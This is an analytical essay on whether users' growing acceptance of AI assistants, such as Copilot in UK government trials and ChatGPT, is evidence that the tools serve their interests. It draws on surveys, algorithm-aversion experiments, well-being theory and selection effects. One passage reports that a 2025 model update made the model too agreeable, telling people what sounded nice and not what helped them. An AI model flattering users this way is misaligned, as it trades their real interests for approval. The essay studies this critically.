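# Does acceptance after use show that deployed AI serves users' interests?

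## What the inference claims and which premises it needs

People who are wary of an AI system often come to like it after using it for a while, and developers, employers and governments tend to take this as a sign that the system is good for its users. Whether they are right is partly a question of psychology and statistics, because approval can rise for several reasons. It is also a philosophical question, because it depends on what it means for something to be good for a person.

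An employer adds an AI assistant to an office worker's email and word-processing software. She expects it to make mistakes and worries a little about her job. A month later she rates it eight out of ten, and she objects when the employer wants the licence back. Does her change of mind show that the assistant is good for her?

*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) describes a similar case. From October 2024 to March 2025, 3,549 staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had licences for Copilot, an assistant that summarises meetings, drafts emails and searches internal documents. Half of the users who answered a survey recalled being "extremely interested" in a licence when they first heard of it, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping theirs. The department acknowledges that nobody measured attitudes before the trial, so the 50% figure relies on users'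 memories, and that the licences went to volunteers and to people whose colleagues had nominated them. Many of these users were probably keener at the start than the worker in the example.

Developers make the same inference about the public. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI told users that it tracks how regularly they return to the product, because a return visit "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the UK's Government Digital Service ran a three-month trial with 20,000 government employees to find out what value Copilot would bring. It defined value as improvements in efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction, so satisfaction counted as part of the value without any inference.

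The inference is that a system serves its users' interests because their acceptance of it rose after they used it. A person's interests, or welfare, are whatever makes that person's life go better for them. A system serves someone's interests if they do better with it than they would have done without it. What would have happened without the system is the counterfactual, which can change over time. At the Department for Work and Pensions, for example, the alternative to a paid Copilot licence was the old software until April 2025, when the department gave all its staff a free, simpler version of Copilot. From then on, the free version was the alternative.

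### Six things called acceptance

Acceptance after use is a favorable attitude, rating or choice about a system, measured after the person has used it. The term covers at least six measurements, which often give conflicting results.

General attitudes toward AI are the furthest removed from the office worker's verdict on her assistant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In it, 49% used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when the question was worded a little differently. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, against 16% who expected a positive one. Adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, were more pessimistic than older adults. By June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according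 to the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The office worker can like her assistant and still dread what AI will do to society, so general attitudes are little evidence for or against the inference.

Users' judgments of helpfulness come closer. In the same February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users said chatbots help. The answer depends heavily on which benefit the question names, though. Only 8% of adults said chatbots help their happiness, while 5% said chatbots hurt it and 36% saw no effect.

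A satisfaction rating does not specify which benefit users have in mind. Users in the Government Digital Service trial rated Copilot 7.7 out of 10 for satisfaction and 8.2 for whether they would recommend it. The recommendation score is partly a judgment about other people.

Continued use is a matter of behavior, and the measured rate depends on how much use counts. The same trial had an adoption rate of around 80%, where an adopter was anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, covers a smaller pilot in which 72% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, but only about 30% of licence holders used the tool on a given working day. It found no evidence that the time people saved had made them more productive, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement.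 An evaluator might caution against making too much of the gap, since a tool can be well worth having even if it is used only twice a week, and three months is a short time in which to see productivity change. But satisfaction, frequency of use and productivity clearly can't be substituted for one another.

Use of a product can rise while users' opinion of it falls. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers and found that use of AI tools had risen for the third year in a row. Tech.co, in *Survey*, reports that in the same survey 33% trusted the tools' accuracy, down from 43% a year earlier, and that the share with favorable views had fallen from 77% in 2023 to 60%. A programmer may keep using a tool she distrusts because it is quick and she checks its work, or because her employer expects her to use it.

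Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. The Government Digital Service came close to measuring it with a survey in which 82% of respondents said they would not want to return to their working conditions before Copilot. But the survey attached no price, and "would not want to" could mean anything from a mild preference to real distress. Willingness to accept also reflects what a person would lose if the tool were taken away now, after she has arranged her work around it, which may be more than she gained by getting it.

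The last measurement is later endorsement, which means that the user looks back and is glad she took up the assistant. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, distinguishes this gladness from feeling happy. To be glad one did something is to prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise. Later endorsement is therefore the only one of the six measurements that includes the right comparison, but it requires the user to imagine the month she would have had without the assistant.

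Developers mostly work with a narrower class of evidence, user approval. This includes any expression of a favorable judgment that they can record, such as a thumbs-up, a preference between two answers, or a return visit.

### What a person's interests might be

Philosophers disagree about what a person's interests are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into three standard families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists favor this view because they can infer wants from choices, while pleasure is harder to observe. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. If a person enjoys her work more but understands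 it less after a month with the assistant, that month could count as a gain on a hedonist account and a loss on an objective list account.

Each account has a well-known difficulty, and two of these bear directly on acceptance. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in, unaware of it. Someone inside would presumably rate it very highly, yet many people think plugging in would be a mistake. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day. He would also score perfectly on continued use and have a high willingness to accept.

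Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, including the desire not to become an addict, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. The second reply comes from the case of an orphan raised in a monastery who is offered work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of either life, so his choice is little evidence of which life would suit him.

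### Why the user's verdict deserves weight

The office worker is in something like the monk's position before she tries the assistant. The case for the inference is strongest at this point.

In 2016 the economist Bernheim gave two reasons for presuming that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being. Our lives are our own, and each of us knows how we feel, while everyone else can only make educated guesses. Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has not overturned this presumption, because its evidence of error concerns only judgments about means, which he calls indirect, and not judgments about ultimate ends, which he calls direct. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas better than apples, and apples better than pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, so she picks it and ends up with pears.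 Her mistake is about what the box contains, and it gives no reason to doubt her judgment about which fruit she likes. When a critic says that someone cares too much about one good and too little about another, and the facts are not in dispute, Bernheim sees a difference of opinion and no objective ground for preferring the critic's.

The office worker's early wariness was based on what she had read about AI assistants and on colleagues' complaints. After a month of using one, she can draw on everything she knew before, plus a good deal that she could have learned only through use. John Stuart Mill made a similar appeal to experience when he ranked pleasures by the preferences of "competent judges", people who had experienced both of the pleasures being compared. The worker has now done her job both with and without the assistant, while her employer may have done it neither way.

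Users also notice benefits that an evaluator measuring only time saved would miss. In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". Anyone who dismisses such testimony needs a reason specific to the case. The general point that people can be wrong about their own good is not enough, because evaluators can be wrong too.

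Harman states the principle that would make such reasoning valid. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be at least as well placed to know and evaluate the facts. Harman states it to criticise arguments that depend on it, but its conditions are a useful guide to what a defender of the inference has to show.

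### The six premises

For rising acceptance to support the conclusion that a system serves its users, the following have to be true, at least roughly:

1. Individuals really changed their minds.
2. They changed because they learned what the system does.
3. What they learned is accurate.
4. Use did not shift the standard they judge by, or the alternative they compare the system with.
5. What passes that standard is in their interests.
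6. Where developers train an AI system on approval, the link between approval and interests survives the training.

*Real change.* If we follow one worker for a month, we can see whether she changed her mind. A group's average, however, can also rise because unhappy users leave or stop answering surveys. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers, which allowed a partial check. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, which modestly supports the inference. But the randomly chosen staff returned only 18% of the 300 diaries, around 54 people, so the test could have missed a fair-sized difference, and those who had no use for the tool may have been the ones who didn't return a diary.

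*Learning.* *Proactive Computing* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act before the user asks, summarises decades of research on why people adopt technology. The factors include perceived usefulness, ease of use, social influence and "facilitating conditions", meaning the support around the user. The last two can raise acceptance of a tool that does very little. Both UK departments observed social influence. At Work and Pensions, managers and peers often encouraged staff to adopt Copilot; at Business and Trade, some users said they were less inclined to use it when their line managers were hesitant. So the office worker may have come to like her assistant because her colleagues praise it.

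The inference needs users to judge the benefits accurately. The headline benefit in the Government Digital Service trial, 26 minutes saved per day, comes from users' own estimates, which they picked from ranges running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". If those estimates are too high, satisfaction that rests on them is too high as well. Harman illustrates the general problem with an explorer who knows in advance that her expedition will turn up misleading evidence, enough to convince her that she has made an important discovery and that the trip was worth the expense. The fact that she will be glad she went gives her no reason to go.

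The inference assumes that using the AI does not change the standard by which users judge it. Harman describes a lazy person, rather fond of challenging authority, who considers joining the army reserves. The recruit will become tough and respectful of authority, come to value those traits, and be glad of having joined. The recruit makes no factual mistake, but the later self approves by a standard that the army supplied, and Harman denies that the earlier self should defer to that approval. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises the same worry about AI that recommends, persuades and personalises, which can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. Use can also change the alternative with which users compare the AI. In the Government Digital Service survey, 63% of users believed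 that their productivity would decline without Copilot. People would say this whether the tool had made them faster than they used to be or had made them slower when working without it.

*The right standard.* The three accounts of interests differ here. A hedonist asks whether the worker's days are more pleasant, and her rating is decent evidence of that. An objective list theorist who values knowledge or skill asks whether she has gained or lost either, which her rating may not track at all. Bernheim would defer to her on how to weigh these goods, provided she understands the trade-offs. I suspect many economists would say that much of the disagreement about AI and welfare is about whether people do understand them.

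*Survival under training.* A developer who uses thousands of verdicts like the office worker's to train the next model must assume that approval will still indicate usefulness after that training. The office worker's own verdict does not need this premise. Approval is ordinarily a by-product of usefulness, but training on approval favors whatever raises it, useful or not. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that an update had made its model too agreeable, so that it sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of something that would have helped them. The company withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and said it was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

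If a premise fails, users' acceptance is no longer evidence that the system serves their interests, but this does not show that the system is bad for anyone. The worker's assistant might be excellent even if she came to like it purely because her colleagues did.

### How much evidence a change of mind provides

How much she loses can be put in numbers. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For acceptance after use, that likelihood ratio is

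P(acceptance rises | system serves users) / P(acceptance rises | system does not serve users)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says to multiply the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose an employer gives even odds that an AI assistant serves its staff's interests. Suppose also that staff who use an assistant have a 0.8 probability of accepting it if it serves them. If they have a 0.6 probability of accepting one that doesn't, because people get used to most things, their acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The probability that the assistant serves them then rises from 0.5 to only 0.57, which hardly justifies running a survey. If they have only a 0.2 probability of accepting one that doesn't serve them, acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 and the probability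 rises to 0.8. These numbers are invented, and treating "serves users" as a yes-or-no matter is a simplification. The two results differ only because of how likely staff are to accept an assistant that doesn't serve them, and that likelihood rises when any of the premises fails.

When the ratio is 1, acceptance is not evidence either way. Harman describes choices of this sort, such as whether to have a child now or wait. The person can predict that she will be glad of her decision whichever option she picks, so she cannot use that gladness to choose between them.

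Ratings from more users do not necessarily strengthen the inference. Five independent ratings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together raise the employer's probability that the system does good from 0.5 to about 0.81. But if a system that does no good can win approval, say by being pleasant, it will tend to win approval from many users for the same reason, so their ratings are not independent. A survey of 7,000 people is very strong evidence that acceptance rose, but it may leave the reason as uncertain as it was after the first few hundred responses.

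The employer can learn more when acceptance does not rise than when it does. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, acceptance fails to rise 20% of the time for a good system and 40% of the time for a useless one. If it fails to rise, the employer's probability that the system is good falls from 0.5 to 0.33, more than twice as far as a rise in acceptance would have increased it. When nearly any assistant would please its users after a month, the employer learns more from staff who give up their licences than from staff who keep them.

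## What experience does to trust in algorithms

The office worker warmed to her assistant over a month, but without knowing how well she would have worked without it, we can't tell whether her change of mind reflected the assistant's performance. Psychologists avoid this problem by studying forecasts. When a person and a statistical model both predict something that has already happened, the experimenter can measure which came closer and whether people trust the better forecaster. In these experiments, acceptance does not reliably rise with use, nor does it reliably rise more for systems that perform well, although the inference from acceptance assumes that both tend to happen.

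Much of the research concerns two opposite tendencies. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because people think it comes from an algorithm.

### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers. Each participant used application data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

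Before the paid round, the researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group watched the model forecast 15 students' results and saw each student's true result. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results. A third did both, so they could compare the model's error with their own on every student, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

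The model was the better choice for all four groups. On average, its forecasts would have earned a participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participant's own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower in the group that saw both the model's performance and their own than among people who had not seen the model perform. People who saw that their own mistakes were larger than the model's were not significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

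To test whether people simply preferred their own forecasts, the researchers asked 354 new participants to choose between the model and the forecasts of somebody from the first study. Those who had seen the model perform were again less willing to choose it, though the gap was smaller, at around 24 points. In two online studies, 410 and 1,036 participants instead ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's, and the gap in willingness to choose the model shrank to about 15 points. Seeing a model perform may reduce trust somewhat less when the model outperforms people by more. But the airline studies also drew on a different population and paid participants for one forecast instead of ten, so the comparison is rough.

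Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues kept only these people in the analysis, the drop in willingness to choose the model was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison (the remaining study varied the payment rule).

Some of what people learned was true, so it would be too quick to call this irrational. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It got 6. People who had watched both forecasters expected about 16, which was still far too high but much closer. Their estimate of the model's average error was less accurate than the control group's. They put it at 6.5 ranks, compared with 5.1 in the control group and a true figure of a little over 4. They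 put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right. They therefore still believed the model was the better forecaster, but seeing it perform had made them less willing to bet on it.

One possible explanation is disappointment. If people expect near-perfection from a machine and less from themselves, whether use raises or lowers their acceptance will depend a good deal on what they expected at first. Someone who, like the office worker, expected a bad assistant will be pleasantly surprised by a mediocre one, but even a good model will disappoint someone who expected it to be faultless. The direct evidence is mixed, though. In the smaller airline study, participants who had seen the model said it had performed about as well as they expected.

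Participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice, which may also have led them to choose the human despite early errors. But in the first study, people's average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice round and the paid round.

These participants saw the right answer after every forecast, which users of AI systems often don't. No one tells the office worker what her emails should have said, and she may never notice most of the assistant's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. If they are right, a system can keep its users' acceptance either by making few errors or by making errors that are hard to see.

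### Trust that comes before experience

A fall in trust implies that there was some trust to begin with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much people trust an algorithm that they have not yet seen perform. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a final estimate. The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

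Suppose you first guess 100, receive advice of 140 and settle on 120. You have moved 20 of the 40 units toward the advice, so your weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if you ignored the advice and 1 if you adopted it fully.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half read that it came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate, since the algorithm averaged people's guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (0.38 against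 0.26).

Researchers in the field did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the romance experiment to 119 academics, mostly reached through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.12 less.

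The two papers agree better than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from the 2015 studies, without any practice round, and let people choose whose forecast would set their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, as did 66% of those choosing between it and themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not yet seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. The simplest reading is that people start out fairly trusting and lose trust once they watch the algorithm make mistakes. One exception, which Logg and colleagues cite, is a 1999 study by Dijkstra, whose participants went on agreeing more with an "expert system" than with a human on logic problems even after seeing the system err.

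Both groups received identical advice, but people gave the number 163 half as much weight again when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Their initial trust therefore reflected their idea of algorithms, not the quality of this one. This is a reason to prefer acceptance after use as evidence, since only users have had a chance to learn how good the algorithm is. However, the 2015 participants had that chance and made worse choices.

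People can also trust an algorithm more than a person and still trust it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. To be accurate, participants should have roughly averaged their own guess with the one person's, giving that advice a weight of 0.5, and more or less replaced their guess with the average of the 314, giving that a weight near 1. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, so they underused both, and the algorithm by more.

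Experience in forecasting did not help people use algorithmic advice either. The researchers gave the same four problems, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber sanctions, to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals made forecasts at work more often, and they discounted advice from both people and algorithms. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from a person, but the professionals did worse than the public with advice from an algorithm because they made so little use of it. Their experience was in forecasting, not with this particular algorithm, so the result is not direct evidence of how use affects trust. It does count against a general rule that more experienced judges have a more accurate view of a tool.

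### A little control

Letting people change an imperfect model's forecasts can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 participants to predict high-school students' scores on a standardised maths test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

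People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a study with 816 people, 47% chose a model that they could not change, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can't improve a forecast much when it misses by 17.5, so most of this extra acceptance has little to do with the quality of the forecasts. The participants still made smaller errors and earned more money, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did.

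People made all of those choices before they had used the model. The final study tested repeated use with feedback, which makes it the closest of these experiments to the office worker's month. Its 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or use them as a guide however they liked. Participants rated their satisfaction with the process, learned how large their errors had been and what they had earned, then rated the process again and chose a method for the second round.

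People who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied from the start. After the feedback, satisfaction fell significantly only among people who had to use the forecasts unchanged, although their results were, if anything, the best. People who used the model freely had made significantly larger errors than this group and earned less. Being able to change the forecasts also increased trust in the model. For the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to make changes chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not.

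Dietvorst and colleagues present this tolerance of error as a benefit, and it does help get people to use a good model, but it also makes satisfaction weaker evidence that a model is good. They write that control made satisfaction "more impervious to performance feedback". When satisfaction responds less to performance, a system that performs badly is nearly as likely to satisfy its users as one that performs well, so the likelihood ratio from the previous section moves toward 1. An assistant that drafts emails for the office worker to edit is much more like the model that people could use freely than the one they could not change.

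A defender of the users' verdict could fairly reply that having a say in one's own work may be valuable in itself. If so, the extra satisfaction reflected a real benefit that the error scores left out. Having that say need not reduce accuracy much, either. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the model's estimates unchanged (18.2). Those who chose to use the model freely missed by 20.3, and those who did without it by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so these differences may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, giving up two percentiles of accuracy to feel in charge of one's work isn't obviously a mistake.

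### What the pooled experiments add

Several teams have since statistically combined hundreds of such results in meta-analyses. They mostly report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Below, a negative d means that people favored humans over AI.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI option about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Responses were more negative in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that some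 of the reported aversion comes from asking people to imagine situations they have never experienced.

People favor AI for some tasks and humans for others, which an average can hide. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, sorted 442 effect sizes from 163 studies by whether people regard AI as more capable than humans at the task, and whether they think the task calls for attention to the individual. Where AI seemed more capable and personal attention seemed unnecessary, people favored AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they favored humans (d = −0.50). MIT's own account of the work, *How we really judge AI* (2025), gives fraud detection as a task where people welcome AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests that people see themselves as unique and doubt that a machine can grasp their situation.

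This explains some of the disagreement between the early experiments. Guessing a stranger's weight or a song's chart position doesn't require personal attention. Even the romance task in Logg and colleagues was about other people's tastes, so no participant had to worry whether the algorithm understood them. Qin and colleagues' supplementary tables show that much of the variation remains unexplained. When they split the tasks at the median on both questions, the average in the favorable group was 0.20, but they expect 80% of new studies of that kind to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new study could easily find aversion even under the conditions that favor AI.

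The framework is also mostly about differences between tasks, whereas in the 2015 experiments the task stayed the same and only people's experience changed. The framework would connect to these experiments if seeing a model err lowers its perceived capability. Confidence in the model did fall, but this accounted for only part of the drop in use. Among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

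The summaries conflict on some questions. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms with no body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. The two teams selected different studies, which can evidently change the answer.

The trend over time seems to give more support to the view that acceptance grows with use. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI became less negative over the years, especially judgments of its competence, and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which draws on 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, also describes a small and decreasing reluctance. Familiarity could have produced this trend, but so could changes in what experimenters asked and whom they recruited, or improvements in AI itself, since the systems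 of 2024 were far more capable than those of 2010. The trend does not extend to every kind of attitude, as Americans' general concern about AI has grown since 2021.

These analyses also don't match what a developer wants to know. Li and colleagues define acceptance as a favorable attitude toward AI, or as the decision to use it and the first use, before it becomes part of daily routine. The office worker's rating comes after that point. Qin and colleagues included only articles published in 2022 or earlier, before the mass use of chatbots. The forecasting models in those articles were also much narrower than a chatbot. A chatbot can fail at one request and succeed at the next, and its user can rephrase a request that went badly.

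Finally, acceptance can rise even when the algorithm does not improve. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23, about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues report. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests, in particular of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of presenting the task as more objective. If the algorithm is better than the human alternative, people benefit from being persuaded to accept it. But the same methods might well work for a poor algorithm, and an employer who used them could not cite the staff's acceptance as evidence that the tool was good.

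### Trying ChatGPT without a task

People in the forecasting studies lost trust as they gained experience, but acceptance of chatbots seems to grow with experience. Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Use matters*, tested this in a controlled laboratory experiment that gave participants three semi-structured 20-minute sessions with unmodified ChatGPT. They found that merely using ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI. This is stronger evidence than a survey that finds users more favorable than non-users, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it.

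How people used the technology made a large difference to their acceptance, which rose most after guided exploration with no practical purpose. This kind of use also encouraged what Flaßhoff and colleagues call solutionism, the view that technology solves all major problems.

These participants' greater acceptance may be a reasonable response to what they learned. Somebody who explores a chatbot learns more about what it can do than somebody who uses it only to fix a spreadsheet, and a person who had underestimated ChatGPT would be right to think better of it after exploring it. This would explain why exploration raises acceptance the most.

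Some of the attitudes that rose are hard to defend in this way, however. Flaßhoff and colleagues report that engagement with AI can shape "uncritical beliefs about its future capabilities". People can't learn what AI will be able to do in ten years by chatting with a current system for twenty minutes or an hour. A fluent conversation might impress them enough that they extrapolate from it, and familiarity might also raise their expectations. The experiment shows that use caused the rise, but not how much of it came from what people learned and how much from how the experience felt. It also measured attitudes toward AI, and someone can come to believe in the promise of AI without having found any use for it.

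Together with the forecasting studies, this result makes acceptance a poor guide to whether AI serves users' interests. People rejected a model that would have earned them more money, and they warmed to AI most after sessions in which it had no task to do for them. Seeing errors may explain part of the difference. Forecasting participants repeatedly saw that the model's predictions were wrong, whereas someone exploring with a chatbot has no answer key to check its responses against. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment described here compared chatbot users who had an answer key with users who didn't.

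### The user's good

Forecasting experiments can identify a mistaken choice only because the researchers decided in advance what counted as success. They paid for accuracy, so a participant who wanted the money should have picked the more accurate forecaster. But the bonus was only part of what mattered to participants, who may have found it dull to leave every forecast to a model, or enjoyed testing their own judgment when the difference in pay was forty cents. Dietvorst and colleagues asked about satisfaction in their study of repeated use. In the other experiments, the researchers recorded choices, weights, confidence or attitudes, none of which measures how well things went for the participants.

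*Generative AI boosts performance but diminishes experience in creative writing*, an experiment with 225 university students, comes closer because it measured the results of the work separately from the experience of doing it. Some students completed a creative writing task with ChatGPT and the others without it. ChatGPT made the writing more creative and the task easier, particularly for students whose first language was not English, but it also reduced how much students valued and enjoyed the task. Students who mainly needed a good piece of writing probably gained from using it, while those who signed up because they like writing may have lost more than they gained, even though their work was better.

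## How the loss of dissatisfied users raises average approval

People who dislike a deployed system tend to stop using it, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides who uses it. A developer who surveys the remaining users hears mostly from people who liked the system, so average approval can rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose 1,000 people start using an AI assistant and rate it out of ten after a week. Half of them give it 8 and half give it 4, for an average of 6.0. Over the next three months, 50 people from the first group and 400 from the second give it up. The developer then surveys the remaining 550, who all give the same rating as before:

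(450 × 8 + 100 × 4) / 550 = 4,000 / 550 ≈ 7.3

The average has risen by 1.3 points because satisfied users now make up 82% of the people answering, up from 50%. The average can rise in this way even if everyone still answering has become less satisfied. If all 550 had lowered their rating by one point, the average would be 6.3, which is still higher than at the start.

The same thing happens in any group whose members leave at different rates, as Vaupel and Yashin (1985) showed in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. Among people who have given up smoking, for example, the relapse rate falls over time. This could happen even if nobody's resolve got stronger, because if some people had a constant high risk of relapse and others a constant low one, the high-risk people would relapse first. Vaupel and Yashin extend the point to any trait associated with leaving. If the fatter members of an animal species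 die sooner, the average weight of the survivors can stay level even while each of them gains weight.

Continued use has this weakness as well. In *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) examined 1,000 customers of a subscription business. At the end of the first year, 63% renewed. By the twelfth year only 183 were left, and 95% of those renewed. Conventional wisdom puts such a rise down to growing loyalty, but a model in which no customer ever becomes more loyal reproduces it. In the model, each customer decides whether to renew by tossing a coin. The coins have different odds, but the odds of any one coin never change. The share of remaining customers who renew in year t is then

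renewal rate = (δ + t − 1) / (γ + δ + t − 1)

where γ and δ describe how the odds vary among customers. With values estimated from the first seven renewals (γ = 0.704 and δ = 1.182), the formula gives 63% for the first year and 95% for the twelfth.

The model's good fit doesn't prove that each customer's odds of cancelling stayed the same, and it fit a second set of customers from the same business less well. But when Fader and colleagues let those odds change over time, they found that a customer's odds of cancelling were more likely to rise than to fall. Their data are not about AI, but OpenAI counts return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and the return rate of any group of users could likewise rise because those most likely to leave have already left.

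### Who gives feedback and who joins

Users who stay with a product can also be missing from the evidence, because pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is optional. If 500 users are satisfied and 500 are not, and 10% of the satisfied press thumbs-up while 5% of the dissatisfied press thumbs-down, two-thirds of the feedback will be positive. If the dissatisfied users then tire of complaining and only 2% press thumbs-down, the positive share rises to 83%. Feedback can also understate satisfaction if angry users are the most likely to respond. People who are very pleased or very displeased are the most likely to post online product reviews, so the balance of reviews depends on the size of each group and how readily its members post.

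The first people to adopt a system are often those who expected to like it, as the volunteers for Copilot licences at the Department for Work and Pensions probably did, so early ratings tend to overstate how much everyone else will like it. As less enthusiastic people join, the average tends to fall, even if everyone who tries the system warms to it. Take the growth in chatbot use that Gottfried and colleagues found. Suppose the first 33 in every 100 adults rate chatbots at 8, and the 16 who had joined them by 2026 would have said 4 before trying one and say 5 afterwards. The average among users drops from 8 to about 7, although a third of users think more of chatbots than before and nobody thinks less of them. Likewise, when a product loses its dissatisfied users, the average can rise even if nobody has come to like it more.

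### What a poll can show

Polls of the general public include people who have given up AI, so they are a useful check on surveys of users. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, 1,241 of whom took part both times. Respondents said how often they had used AI in the past month and whether they thought its impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative.

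| AI use in the past month | Share of adults, spring → summer | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% → 21% | 11% → 9% | 46% → 54% |
| Once to a few times | 45% → 45% | 15% → 14% | 47% → 40% |
| Many times or almost daily | 38% → 34% | 23% → 29% | 34% → 29% |
| All adults | | 17% → 18% | 42% → 39% |

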